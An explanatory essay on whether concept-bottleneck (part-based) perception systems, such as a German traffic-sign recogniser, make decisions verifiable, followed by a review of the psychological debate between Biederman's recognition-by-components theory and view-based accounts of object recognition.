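# Can part-based checks make a perception system's decisions verifiable?

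## What it means to check a decision by its parts

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into statements about what is there, such as a pedestrian, a tumour or a road sign. Nearly all such systems now use neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from large sets of labelled examples rather than from written instructions. This makes them accurate but hard to check, because nobody can tell from a network's millions of numerical settings why it gave a particular answer. Part-based checking is one proposed remedy. Engineers build the system so that it first names the parts it finds in an image, such as a red border or a wheel, and then identifies the object by a rule that people can examine. Vision psychologists have long argued over whether people recognise objects this way.

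In *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024) built a sign recogniser for a car that drives itself on the motorway but must hand control back to the driver at construction zones, which it identifies by the roadwork sign. They built it in two ways, using photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The plain version is a single network that takes a photograph and outputs a label, such as "roadwork". The part-based version has two stages. The first reports which of 43 named parts the photograph shows, where "part" covers colours and symbols as well as shapes. The number of parts matches the number of signs by coincidence. For a roadwork sign, the correct report is a white ground, a red border, a triangle and a construction-site symbol. The second stage receives only this report, as a row of ones and zeros, and turns it into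 a label.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its usual name and notation. A learned part detector g turns the image x into a list of parts g(x), and a part rule f turns that list into the decision f(g(x)). The list is called the "bottleneck" because f gets all its information about the image from it. A part rule can also raise an alarm when the reported parts make no sense together, for instance when one sign is reported as both round and triangular.

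Some part rules are plain logic, such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign" and "not octagonal implies not a stop sign", both from *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026). In the roadwork system, f is instead a small neural network, but this matters less than one might fear. The extra structure reduced accuracy somewhat. Over 50 training runs, the part-based version labelled an average of 97.3% of test photographs correctly, compared with 99.1% for the plain version.

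### Two claims inside one decision

The best part-based version missed only one roadwork sign. Its detector detected the white background, the red border and the triangle but not the construction symbol. The system defines a yield sign as those three parts without a symbol, so f returned "yield", and a real car would not have prompted the driver to take over.

A false negative is a failure to report something that is present, and a false positive is a report of something that is not there. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2022) illustrates both with cyclists. Failing to recognize an odd-looking cyclist is a false negative, and classifying a person walking beside a bicycle as a cyclist is a false positive. Recall is the share of the things present that the system reports, so a system that finds 98 of 100 roadwork signs has a recall of 98%. Recall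 can also be calculated for a single part, such as the share of roadwork sign photographs in which the detector reports the triangle.

The missed sign shows why "this decision is right" contains two claims. The first is that f gives the right label whenever the reported parts are right. The second is that g's report matches what is actually there. If both hold, the label is right. Here f processed the list correctly, but the list was wrong. Costa de Araujo and colleagues sorted all 12,630 of their test photographs using this distinction.

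| | All parts right | At least one part wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Whenever the system got the label wrong, it also got at least one part wrong. In the 57 photographs in the top right corner, it reached the right label from a false description. One of them shows a sign marking the end of an 80 km/h limit, and the detector reported a red border that the sign does not have, perhaps because of the dark background. Checking only the label would have missed this error. Koh and colleagues therefore measure task accuracy, which is how often the label is right, separately from concept accuracy, which is how often the parts are right.

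### Checking the rule

The claim about the rule is easier to check because f depends only on a short list. There are 43 kinds of sign and so 43 correct lists. An engineer can run f on each list and look at the output without understanding the small network inside. The zero in the table already comes close to this check. Since f always returns the same label for the same list, one correctly described photograph of each kind of sign is enough to check f for that sign.

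It also helps to know what f does when the detector makes a mistake. Flipping each of the 43 entries in each of the 43 correct lists gives 1,849 lists with exactly one error, which a computer can check in moments. This check would have shown, before anyone tested a photograph, that f changes its answer from "roadwork" to "yield" when the detector misses the construction symbol. The full set of possible lists is far larger (2 to the power of 43, or about 8.8 trillion), but most of them describe signs that could not exist, and a plausibility rule can exclude those.

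When the rule is written as logic, people can read it or have a program check it. *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that keeps a small set of such rules and uses a neural network to pick one for each image. Suppose the set has two rules for "apple", "red" and "red and not square". Both require "red", so the system can never answer "apple" unless the detector has reported "red", whichever rule the network picks. An engineer can establish this before the system goes into use.

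Reading a rule involves judging whether it is a good one. A list of parts can define a roadwork sign more or less completely, because authorities design road signs to a specification, but it is much less obvious that a list could define a cyclist as completely.

### Checking the parts

Photographs have no equivalent of the 43 lists. The roadwork system takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers, which have too many possible combinations to list. More fundamentally, nobody has a written definition of which arrangements of pixels show a red border, which is why engineers train a detector. The claim that g reports the right parts is about both a learned component and the world in front of the camera, so supporting it requires comparing the two.

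Correct decisions are poor evidence that a system has correctly identified the parts behind them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If engineers train it only on whether it should have stopped, without labelling which of the two was present, its detector can learn to report "red light" for either one. The car then stops correctly, but its stated reason is false when there is a pedestrian and no red light. This error does no damage until the rule changes. If a new exception lets the car proceed in an emergency when no pedestrian is on the street, the car may drive towards a pedestrian because its detector reported only a red light. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, and they stress that accuracy on the training task cannot reveal it.

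The errors described so far are accidental, but people can also cause errors deliberately with adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model errs where a person would not. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, cites an experiment in which researchers fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. In a part-based system, an attacker can target the recognition of parts as well as the final label. Dankworth and colleagues point out that an altered image may keep the label "stop sign" even though the network no longer recognises the octagon that should support it. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers produce such altered images while the model is learning and supply the correct label with each, so that the model learns to resist them. NIST counts it among the most promising defences but notes that it tends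 to lower accuracy.

### Four meanings of "verifiable"

People who call a part-based system verifiable may mean any of four things, which differ a good deal in what they would establish.

In the weakest sense, a decision can be checked if a person can see which parts the detector reported and how the rule applies to them. For the missed roadwork sign, this kind of inspection traced the fault to one undetected symbol within a minute. But inspection shows only what the system reported, and someone still has to compare the report with the scene. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for building a readable bottleneck that imitates an existing opaque model, warns that if the original model relies on a shortcut, a faithful readable copy may reproduce the shortcut without exposing it. It also warns that people can trust a plausible explanation even when it is inaccurate.

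"Verifiable" can also mean that someone has tested the system on samples and can state an error rate. In the roadwork experiment, 342 of the 12,630 photographs (2.7%) had at least one part wrong. If the photographs were independent draws from the roads where the car will drive, the true rate would probably be within about 0.3 percentage points of that. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. A test set with no snow in it, for example, gives no error rate for snow. Koh and colleagues add that a skewed test set can hide a detector that has learned the wrong thing. If every roadwork sign in the sample had traffic cones beside it, a detector that responded to cones would score very well. An average over ordinary photographs is also a poor guide to how the system would perform against an attacker, who would look for the cases where it fails.

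Formal verification is stricter because it proves mathematically that the system meets a stated property for every input in a stated set, not just for a sample. The part rule's inputs are lists, and such proofs are feasible for it. For the detector, engineers usually try to prove something narrower, for example that no change below a certain size to a given photograph will alter the output, and NIST notes that the proof takes a lot of computation. Such a proof shows that the output is stable, but not that it is correct. Proofs about the whole system have a similar gap if they are stated in terms of the reported parts. As Marconato and colleagues observe, a proof that the car always stops for a pedestrian is worth little if what the detector labels "pedestrian" does not match the pedestrians in the street.

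The last meaning comes from engineering practice and regulation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are based on safety cases, according to ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft text, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that manufacturers must describe the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including road types, weather and lighting, and that the draft sets no numerical pass mark.

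A safety case therefore covers a whole system in its setting rather than a single decision. It can combine inspection, test results and proofs, and it can include an imperfect part detector if developers show that something else catches the detector's mistakes. Costa de Araujo and colleagues designed their sign recogniser to supply evidence for such a case. The strength of the case depends on its evidence and on the people who assess it. A part reported by the system adds little evidence, and helps assessors little, if nobody has checked it against the actual road scene.

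Salay and Czarnecki, among others, hold that when a system reasons from named, human-readable concepts, engineers can inspect and assure its decisions piece by piece, which they cannot do with a bare label. Others object that the part detectors are also learned networks, with the same kinds of weakness as the classifier they replace, so the design moves the problem to the detectors without solving it.

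## The theory that people recognise objects by their parts

Psychologists were debating whether people recognise objects by their parts well before anyone built a concept bottleneck. The best-known theory that they do comes from Irving Biederman, an American vision psychologist. His paper *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) proposed that people identify a chair or a giraffe by finding a few simple volumes in the image, such as blocks, cylinders and wedges, and registering how they fit together. He named these volumes geons, for "geometrical ions", and argued that 36 kinds are enough. He compared them to phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another. English speakers make all their words from about 44 phonemes, and the order matters as much as the choice. "Fur" and "rough", for example, use the same phonemes in a different order.

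People are slow and unreliable at judging whether a line is 10, 12, 14, 16 or 18 cm long, yet they can name an object after seeing it for a tenth of a second. Biederman concluded from this that recognition cannot depend on fine measurement and must use distinctions with only two or three possible answers, such as straight or curved. He limited the theory to the first moment of recognising an isolated, unexpected object with definite boundaries. This excludes sand and water, which people probably recognise by texture and colour, and he warned that faces may also be a special case.

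### The debt to Marr and Nishihara

Marr and Nishihara (1977) had laid some of the groundwork ten years earlier in *Representation and Recognition of the Spatial Organization of Three Dimensional Shapes*, where they asked what makes a description of a shape useful for recognition. A viewer must be able to derive the description from an image with a reasonable amount of computation. The same shape should always get the same description, and similar shapes should get similar descriptions that still capture the fine differences between them.

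These requirements led Marr and Nishihara to prefer describing objects relative to their own axes rather than as they look from where the viewer stands. A hand looks different from every angle even if the fingers never move, so a viewer relying on how it looks would need a great many descriptions just to tell a left hand from a right. A description based on the object's own axes stays the same as the viewer moves, but the viewer must first find those axes in the image. Marr and Nishihara illustrated the idea with animals made of pipe cleaners, which people can tell apart by the arrangement and relative sizes of a few sticks.

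Biederman still described objects as sets of volumes, divided where the outline turns sharply inward, but he thought one kind of volume was too few. Pipe-cleaner animals differ only in layout and proportions, and people judge proportions poorly. People can recognise the figures partly because legs and necks are roughly cylindrical, and partly because each animal has a label beside it. He doubted that people would recognise a pipe-cleaner desk. He also left open whether the brain builds a three-dimensional model, because the edges in a flat image are enough to identify each volume, or geon.

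### From edges to an object

According to this theory, recognition starts with edge extraction. The visual system finds where brightness, colour or texture changes abruptly, which gives something like a line drawing.

Two things then happen at once. One is a search for nonaccidental properties, which are features of the edges in an image that would hardly ever appear there unless the object had them too. For example, a curved wire looks straight only to an eye placed exactly in the plane of the curve, so it is safe to assume that an edge that looks straight is straight. Biederman used five such properties: straightness, smooth curvature, symmetry, parallelism, and the meeting of several edges at one point. All five remain in the image through most changes of viewpoint, whereas metric properties, such as lengths and angles, change as soon as the object turns.

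The visual system cuts a drawing into regions at deep concavities, the inward notches that usually appear where two volumes meet, such as where a cup's handle joins its side. People agree closely about where to make these cuts, even on nonsense objects they have never seen.

The next stage identifies each region as a geon. A geon is the volume that a flat shape, its cross section, sweeps out as it moves along an axis; a circle moving along a straight line makes a cylinder. Four attributes define it:

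- The edges of the cross section are straight or curved.
- The cross section looks the same after both reflection and a quarter turn (like a square), after reflection only (like a rectangle), or after neither.
- Its size stays constant along the axis, grows, or grows and then shrinks, as in a lemon.
- The axis is straight or curved.

Multiplying the options, 2 × 3 × 3 × 2, gives the 36 geons. Each option produces a nonaccidental property in the image. For example, a brick shows three parallel edges and an inner corner where three edges meet, while a cylinder shows two parallel edges and no such corner. This is why, according to the theory, parts should be easier to detect reliably than whole objects. The reasoning applies to detectors that use nonaccidental properties, and a network trained on labelled photographs may not use them.

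Finally, the visual system compares the geons and their arrangement with structural descriptions in memory, each of which represents an object as a set of parts and the relations between them. The match can be partial, so a chair with a missing leg still counts as a chair. The relations are essential for telling apart objects with the same parts. A cup and a pail both consist of a cylinder and an arc, but the arc joins the cylinder's side in a cup and its top in a pail. A list of parts alone, like the one in the German sign recogniser, would be identical for both, and would do little to distinguish a cyclist from a person walking beside a bicycle.

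### How many objects 36 geons can describe

Biederman checked whether so small a vocabulary could cover everything people recognise. He counted five relations between a pair of joined geons.

| Relation | Options |
|---|---|
| Relative size: larger, smaller or about equal | 3 |
| Position: above, below or beside (a relation he estimated to apply to 80% of objects) | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 |
| Type of join: end to end or end to side | 2 |
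| Join on a long or a short surface of the first geon | 2 |
| Join on a long or a short surface of the second geon | 2 |

The product is 57.6. There are 36 × 36 = 1,296 pairs of geons, and 1,296 × 57.6 gives about 74,649 possible two-geon objects. A third geon can be any of the 36 and attach in 57.6 ways, which raises the total to about 154 million. These totals count a cylinder above a wedge and a wedge below a cylinder as two different objects. Correcting for this roughly halves both totals.

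Biederman estimated how many objects people know by starting from fewer than 1,500 common categories, such as chairs and elephants, and doubling the figure to be safe. He allowed ten visibly different types for each category, which gives 30,000 objects. A person would have to learn 4.5 a day up to the age of 18 to know them all. Known objects would then fill only about one in 5,000 of the possible three-geon descriptions. He inferred that two or three geons are enough to identify most things, and that changing one geon or one relation will rarely turn one known object into another, so pairs like the cup and the pail would be unusual.

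If that were true of machines as well, a misreported part would nearly always produce a description that fits no known object, and a plausibility rule could catch it. But this also requires known objects to be spread fairly evenly over the possible descriptions, which Biederman assumed with only informal demonstrations as support. The sign recogniser's correct lists make up a much smaller share of the possible descriptions than known objects do in his theory, yet one missed symbol was enough to turn "roadwork" into "yield". Sign designers reuse the same triangles and borders, so the correct lists are similar to one another. Some natural categories probably have similar descriptions too. Biederman notes that Asian and African elephants have the same description as far as their largest parts go.

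### Experiments on incomplete and damaged drawings

Biederman and his colleagues tested whether people can recognise an object from a few of its parts. They made line drawings of 36 common objects, nine each with two, three, six and nine parts, and versions with parts missing. An aeroplane, for example, needed nine parts to look complete, and its three-part version showed only a fuselage and two wings. Each of 48 people saw 99 of these pictures for 100 milliseconds each and named the objects as fast as possible. A jumble of lines immediately followed each picture to cut off further processing of it. When people saw only three or four parts of a six- or nine-part object, they named it correctly almost 90% of the time. They took no longer to name complete objects with many parts than simple ones, which counts against the idea that people recognise an object by tracing its outline bit by bit.

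The experimenters kept the largest parts of each object, and occasionally a small one they judged especially informative, such as an animal's eye. The result therefore concerns the best few parts rather than a random few. Biederman points out that partly hidden objects would require a different experiment. A pedestrian behind a parked car, for example, may show none of the best parts.

Another set of experiments compared line drawings with colour photographs of the same objects, shown for 50 to 100 milliseconds. People identified the photographs 11 milliseconds faster on average, but with a 3.9% higher error rate. Colour gave no advantage even for objects with a typical colour, such as bananas. This fits the theory, though Biederman grants that any theory based on edges would predict the same. He also grants that colour may well help when edges are faint.

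The contour-deletion experiment is harder to explain without assuming that people use parts. The experimenters made two damaged drawings of each of 35 objects. In the "recoverable" one they erased the middles of lines, so that a viewer could fill each gap by continuing the line. In the "nonrecoverable" one they erased the notches between parts, so that continuing the lines ran one part into the next. For instance, the curve of a cup's handle continued smoothly into its rim. People failed to name 65% of the recoverable drawings at 100 milliseconds, but named them accurately with enough time. The median error rate for the nonrecoverable drawings was 100%. Even people who had seen the intact pictures beforehand and had five seconds to respond failed more than 60% of the time.

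The nonrecoverable drawings had also lost many of their corners, which help to identify geons. Biederman and a colleague therefore erased 25%, 45% or 65% of the lines in drawings of 18 objects, either at the corners or in mid-line, without letting the remaining lines join up wrongly. When people saw drawings with 65% of the lines missing for 100 milliseconds, their error rate was 54% if the corners had been erased and 31% if the middles had. At 750 milliseconds, both rates fell below 10%. This suggests that missing corners mostly slowed recognition, while lines that suggested the wrong parts prevented it.

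The evidence supports parts of some kind, but not geons specifically. Biederman acknowledges that no experiment in the paper tested his set of geons, or even the claim that the number of part types is limited. Seventeen of the 36 geons were enough to describe all 180 parts in the complete drawings, but the experimenters had divided those drawings into parts by eye, and another set of part types might have worked equally well.

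### Keeping track of which property belongs to which part

Any brain or computer that works this way faces what researchers call the binding problem. Suppose the object is a vertical cylinder on top of a tilted wedge, and a network has separate units for "cylinder", "wedge", "vertical", "tilted", "above" and "below". If all six units are on, the same pattern also fits a tilted cylinder underneath a vertical wedge, so the network cannot tell the two objects apart even though it has detected every property correctly.

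In 1992 Biederman and John Hummel, also a psychologist, published a neural network called JIM that solves the problem by timing. Units that describe the same part fire together, at a different moment from the units that describe another part. For example, the units for "cylinder", "vertical" and "above" fire together, and those for "wedge", "tilted" and "below" fire together at another moment. Later units each respond to a whole group, such as a vertical cylinder that is above, perpendicular to and smaller than something else. The combination of these later units identifies the object.

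JIM showed that a network could build and use structural descriptions, but it was far from a working vision system. Biederman (2001) concedes in *Recognizing Depth-Rotated Objects* that it accepted only simplified line drawings, a limit he blames on the edge-finding software of the time, and that it failed on a number of images. He also grants that timed firing may be too slow to explain how people recognise things in a tenth of a second.

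The sign recogniser avoids the binding problem because its engineers defined parts that already combine features. "Red border" is a single entry in its list, so the system never has to detect redness and a border separately and then connect them. This is practical for signs, which use few combinations, but it would be much harder for objects in general, since listing every arrangement of two geons would take tens of thousands of entries.

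### When viewpoint should not matter

Nonaccidental properties survive most rotations, so people should be able to recognise an object from an angle they have never seen. Exceptions include a view along the length of a cylinder, which shows only a disc. In 1993 Biederman and Peter Gerhardstein set out three conditions under which viewpoint should make little or no difference. The object must divide into geons. Its structural description must differ from those of the other objects it might be. The two views must also give the same structural description, so turning the object must not hide a part or reveal a new one.

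Researchers who favour stored views often use bent paper clips as stimuli, but these fail the condition that objects have different descriptions, because every clip is a chain of similar thin cylinders and only the angles vary. In line drawings of ten such clips, Biederman and Gerhardstein replaced each middle segment with a different geon. People studied one of the altered clips and then looked for it among 20 images, in which it appeared at rotations of up to 60 degrees. Their response times rose by about one second per 5,000 degrees, or 12 milliseconds for the largest rotation. Biederman reports that with plain clips, people made so many errors that their response times were essentially uninterpretable.

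Critics objected that people who know the target and the few alternatives can look for the part that differs. In *One-shot viewpoint invariance in matching novel objects*, Biederman and Bar (1999) responded by testing people on objects they had not studied in advance. People saw two brief images of a two-part object and judged whether the object had changed. Any change was either nonaccidental, such as a straight part becoming curved, or metric, such as a part becoming longer. The experimenters had matched the two kinds of change so that people noticed them equally often when the viewpoint stayed the same. They then rotated the objects by 57 degrees on average. Among ten people who did the task both with and without rotation, errors on nonaccidental changes rose by 3.3 percentage points, while errors on metric changes rose by 46.2 points to 59.5%, which is worse than guessing.

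That is strong evidence that people rely on nonaccidental properties when an object turns, at least for simple objects with clear parts. It is weaker evidence for complete structural descriptions, because a person could notice that something straight had become curved without representing the whole object as geons and relations. Hayward and Tarr (1997), in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, also met all three conditions and still found that people became slower and less accurate as the viewpoint changed. Biederman and Bar (2000) maintain that people have one representation of an object's shape that is independent of viewpoint and another that records the particular view, and may use the second in some tasks. This could be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can attribute almost any effect of viewpoint to the second representation.

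## The theory that people recognise objects from stored views, and how the dispute ended

People take longer to name familiar objects seen from unusual angles, such as a tricycle from directly in front. Biederman attributed such effects to parts hidden by the angle, or to a second memory of the particular view. His opponents thought that people mostly had memories of particular views. In their view-based account, a person recognises an object by comparing the image with stored views of it rather than with a description of its parts.

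The theory has to explain how people recognise objects from new angles, because an object has unlimited views and nobody can have stored them all. Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*, set out several proposals. Two were central to the dispute with Biederman. One is that people blend the closest stored views, and the other is that they mentally turn the object until it matches a stored view.

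### Interpolating between stored views

Tomaso Poggio and Shimon Edelman published the blending proposal in 1990 as a small neural network. As Edelman explains in *Object Recognition*, measurements of an object's image change smoothly when the object turns smoothly. The proposal relies on this, because it makes views from 20 and 40 degrees a fair guide to the view from 30 degrees.

The network first reduces an image to a list of measurements, such as the positions of the corners. Each stored view is a list of the same kind. For every stored view, one unit in the network works out how far the new list is from the stored one. The unit responds at full strength to a perfect match, and its response falls along a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve as the distance grows. The network then adds up the responses, giving some views more weight than others, and recognises the object if the total passes a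 threshold. With two stored views the total is

score = w₁ · exp(−d₁² / 2σ²) + w₂ · exp(−d₂² / 2σ²)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the two stored views, w₁ and w₂ are their weights, and σ sets how quickly the response fades.

Suppose someone has stored two views of a bent wire, one from 0 degrees and one from 75 degrees. To keep the arithmetic short, let the distance between two views be the difference in their angles, and suppose both weights are 1, σ is 30 degrees and the threshold is 0.7.

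| New view | Response of the 0° unit | Response of the 75° unit | Total | Recognised? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a stored view) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 37.5° (halfway between) | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | Yes |
| −37.5° (outside the pair) | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.46 | No |

The halfway view and the outside view are equally far from the nearest stored view, but only the halfway view passes, because stored views on both sides support it. Experimenters can test this prediction of the theory.

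The calculation does not use parts, so an engineer who inspected such a network could see which stored views an image resembled, but not whether the network had detected a handle or a wheel.

### New views of wires and blobs

Heinrich Bülthoff and Edelman tested the prediction on people. They used computer images of objects that nobody had seen before, mostly bent wires like paper clips. In the training phase, people saw a wire from two camera positions 75 degrees apart on a horizontal circle around it. The camera swung 15 degrees to either side of each position, which gave an impression of solid shape. Afterwards people saw single still images, some of the trained wire and some of similar ones, and pressed a button to say whether each was the trained wire. They got no feedback. The new views lay between the two training positions, beyond them on the same circle, or at right angles to the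 circle. The experimenters also ran a version in which the training positions lay one above the other. Bülthoff and colleagues give these average error rates:

| New views | Training positions side by side | Training positions one above the other |
|---|---|---|
| Between | 9.4% | 17.9% |
| Beyond | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| At right angles | 26.9% | 21.7% |

In both versions, people made about twice as many errors beyond the training positions as between them, as interpolation predicts. Someone with a complete three-dimensional model of the wire should have done equally well at every position.

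The results for right-angle views fit less well. In the toy example, a view 37.5 degrees away at right angles would score 0.49, almost the same as the outside view, but people did much worse than that in one version of the experiment and much better in the other. Bülthoff and colleagues explain this by giving horizontal and vertical changes different weights in the network. The figures make that reasonable, since people did better whenever the new view differed by a sideways turn than when it differed by a tilt. But an extra setting that can be adjusted to fit an awkward result makes the match between network and people less impressive.

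To check whether people failed only because flat pictures gave them too little information about depth, the experimenters showed each eye a slightly different image, as in a 3D film. The average error rate fell from 14.0% to 8.1%, but errors still depended on how far a view was from the trained ones.

A more serious worry is that bent wires are unusual objects. In earlier work by Irvin Rock and his collaborators, people trained on one view of a wire were guessing by the time it had been turned about 40 degrees. Martha Farah and colleagues filled in Rock's wires with a smooth clay surface, making them look like potato crisps, and people became far more accurate over the same turns. Bülthoff and colleagues report that amoeba-like blobs produced the same pattern of errors as wires, so the effect of viewpoint is not confined to wires, though its size clearly depends on the kind of object.

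### Turning an object to the nearest familiar view

The other proposal drew on research into mental rotation. Roger Shepard and his colleagues had found that people take longer to judge whether two objects are identical or mirror images when the angle between the objects is larger, as if they were turning one object in their minds at a steady speed. Shepard did not think people needed to do this to recognise something, but Tarr (1995), in *Rotating objects to recognize them*, argued that they often do.

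For his doctorate at MIT, the psychologist Michael Tarr taught 12 people the names of three objects, "Kip", "Kef" and "Kor". Each had a main stem with the same foot, but the cubes attached to the stem were in different places. People built the objects from toy blocks, which should have encouraged them to form a three-dimensional mental model. They then practised naming pictures of the objects in the orientation they had learned and in three others, each a turn of 130 degrees about a different axis. Tarr mixed in four similar objects without names, so that people could not identify an object from a single cube.

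With practice, people became almost equally fast at all four orientations. Either theory can explain this, because people might have formed a description that works from any angle or simply stored four views. Tarr therefore added a surprise block with 30 new orientations. People with an all-purpose description should cope with these as easily as with the practised ones, whereas people with four stored views should slow down again, especially for orientations further from the nearest stored view.

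People slowed down again. Tarr gives his results as speeds of rotation, and the table shows them converted into the extra time people took for each 90 degrees of rotation.

| Axis of rotation | Start of practice | End of practice | New orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal (object tilts towards or away from the viewer) | 1.18 s | 0.20 s | 1.18 s |
| Vertical (object spins like a top) | 0.54 s | 0.15 s | 0.76 s |
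| Line of sight (picture turns like a wheel) | 0.72 s | 0.22 s | 0.53 s |

Errors also rose with distance from the nearest familiar view. The figures for new orientations exclude orientations between the learned one and the practised 130-degree turn, where times did not rise steadily. Tarr decided to exclude them after seeing the data. He suggests that people interpolate between familiar views that are fairly close together and use something like mental rotation beyond them.

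Practice did not carry over, which is good evidence that people did not form an all-purpose description in this task, even after handling the objects and naming them hundreds of times. But the task was unusual because every object had the same foot, stem and kind of part, so people could succeed only by remembering exactly where the cubes went.

### The exchange of 1995

In 1993, Biederman and Gerhardstein said that viewpoint should hardly matter when objects have distinctive parts that stay visible. Tarr and Bülthoff objected that these conditions were too narrow to describe recognition in general. This was the main point of dispute when the two sides argued in print in 1995.

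Tarr and Bülthoff objected partly to the size of the test. If an experiment has only three objects, one red, one green and one blue, people can tell them apart by colour from any angle, but this is little evidence of how they recognise things elsewhere. Tarr and Vuong, in *Visual Object Recognition*, credit this example to the 1995 paper. A geon that distinguishes one object in a set of ten may likewise be of little use outside the experiment, because thousands of other things share it. Tarr and Bülthoff also doubted Biederman's results with everyday objects, because people have seen chairs, for example, from so many angles that they may well have stored enough views to hide any effect of turning.

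The two sides also disagreed about which kind of recognition a theory should explain. The same animal can be called a bear, a grizzly bear or Gentle Ben, its own name. Biederman concentrated on the name that first comes to mind, usually "bear". His critics wanted one theory that also explained how people tell a grizzly from a brown bear, or one individual from another. In those cases the parts are much the same, and small differences in shape matter.

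Biederman and Gerhardstein replied that the large effects of viewpoint came from stimuli without distinctive parts. At the speeds Tarr measured for new orientations, a 60-degree turn slows recognition by 360 to 790 milliseconds, but the same turn slowed it by only about 12 milliseconds when Biederman and Gerhardstein gave each paper clip its own geon. They also held that people use distinctive parts spontaneously, for fine distinctions as well as for everyday names, and denied that their theory allowed only one structural description for each name.

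Later experiments produced results that each side had to explain. The 1999 matching study by Biederman and Bar found that rotation only slightly impaired performance on nonaccidental changes, even when people had no known target to look for. But *To What Extent Do Unique Parts Influence Recognition Across Changes in Viewpoint?* describes tests with chains of five volumes, of which zero, one, three or five were distinctive shapes and the rest plain tubes. In every case, recognition got worse as the viewpoint changed, including when all five parts were distinctive.

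Biederman and Bar (2000), in *Differing views on views*, offered several explanations for the remaining drop in performance when an object is turned. Turning an object can make a part harder to see without hiding it. The usual test can also exaggerate the drop. If the second picture appears in exactly the same place as the first, people can answer "same" very quickly when nothing on the screen has changed, which makes their responses to every rotated picture look slow by comparison. Moving the second picture to one side reduced the apparent drop.

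They also pointed out that when people matched plain paper clips, the number of errors varied widely between pairs shown at the same angle. When two different clips showed no nonaccidental difference, people mistook them for the same clip up to 85% of the time. It seems people looked for nonaccidental features even in objects chosen because they had so few. These results are hard to explain if the angle alone sets the difficulty.

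By then the two sides had moved closer together. Biederman and Bar quote William Hayward and Tarr as having given up mental rotation as an explanation and now attributing poorer recognition from new views to changes in the information each view provides. Newer view-based models also relied on features that persist when the view changes, which Biederman and Bar took as a step towards their own theory.

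### Evidence for both kinds of information

Hayward, who had worked on the view-based side, described the dispute as waning in *After the viewpoint debate* (2003). Researchers had begun to ask how people combine parts and views instead of which of the two they use. His main example was an experiment by David Foster and Stuart Gilson, who found that both affected people's performance and that their effects added together. If the effects add, a distinctive part makes an object easier to recognise from every angle, but turning the object still makes it harder to recognise. That would explain how one laboratory could keep finding that distinctive parts helped a lot while another kept finding that rotation made recognition harder.

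John Hummel, who had built the JIM network with Biederman, proposed with Brian Stankiewicz that people can describe an object by its parts when they attend to it, but can only match it quickly to a whole view when they ignore it. *Intermediate, Wholistic Shape Representation in Object Recognition* describes a test by Stankiewicz and colleagues that used priming, in which seeing one picture speeds up recognition of a later one. Pictures that people had attended to helped them recognise both the same view and its mirror image, while ignored pictures helped only with the same view.

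Some brain imaging results are also hard to explain by interpolation between stored views. The brain's response to a picture often weakens when the picture repeats, which lets researchers test what the brain treats as the same thing. *Object representations in ventral and dorsal visual streams* reports this weakening for pictures of objects cut in two, such as a split horse. Nobody has stored views of a split horse, and a split horse does not lie between two views of a whole one, so a match between pieces is the more natural explanation. But the response also depended on the exact arrangement, so the experiments do not favour an explanation based on parts alone.

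Most of the field has settled on some mixture of the two theories. The textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Sinauer) predicts that neither camp will prove completely right or completely wrong. But the claim that people use both mechanisms can fit almost any result unless it also specifies when each one operates, as the attention account does.

### People and networks on the arrangement of parts

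Both camps agreed that the arrangement of an object's features matters. More recently, researchers have asked whether artificial networks are sensitive to that arrangement. Most have tested convolutional networks trained to label photographs. These networks pass small filters over an image and combine the results in layers.

Hummel and Stankiewicz taught people a few simple figures and then showed them altered versions. Some alterations moved a part but kept its relation to the others, such as being above its neighbour, while others changed that relation. According to *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for networks, people were much more likely to mistake an altered figure for the original when the relations had stayed the same. Gaurav Malhotra, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave figures of this kind to two standard convolutional networks, which treated both kinds of altered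 figure as equally similar to the original.

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder showed people and neural networks pictures of objects that had been taken apart and put back together wrongly, with all the right local features in the wrong places. These "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks, according to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*. Confusion is the better response, because a network that confidently labels a wrongly assembled animal has not checked how the animal fits together. Baker and Elder also tried networks that other researchers had modified, in training or structure, to be more like the brain, but the changes did not help, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022). Elder suspects that networks need training on a wider range of tasks than naming categories. He warns that a traffic-monitoring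 system that perceives only fragments could misjudge the risk to vulnerable road users.

Networks may not use the arrangement of parts because labelling photographs seldom requires it. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes BagNet, a network that classifies an image using only small patches and so cannot represent overall shape. It still behaved much like several standard networks and made similar errors. The same review describes pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat", while the networks showed a texture bias of 57.1% to 82.8%, depending on their design.

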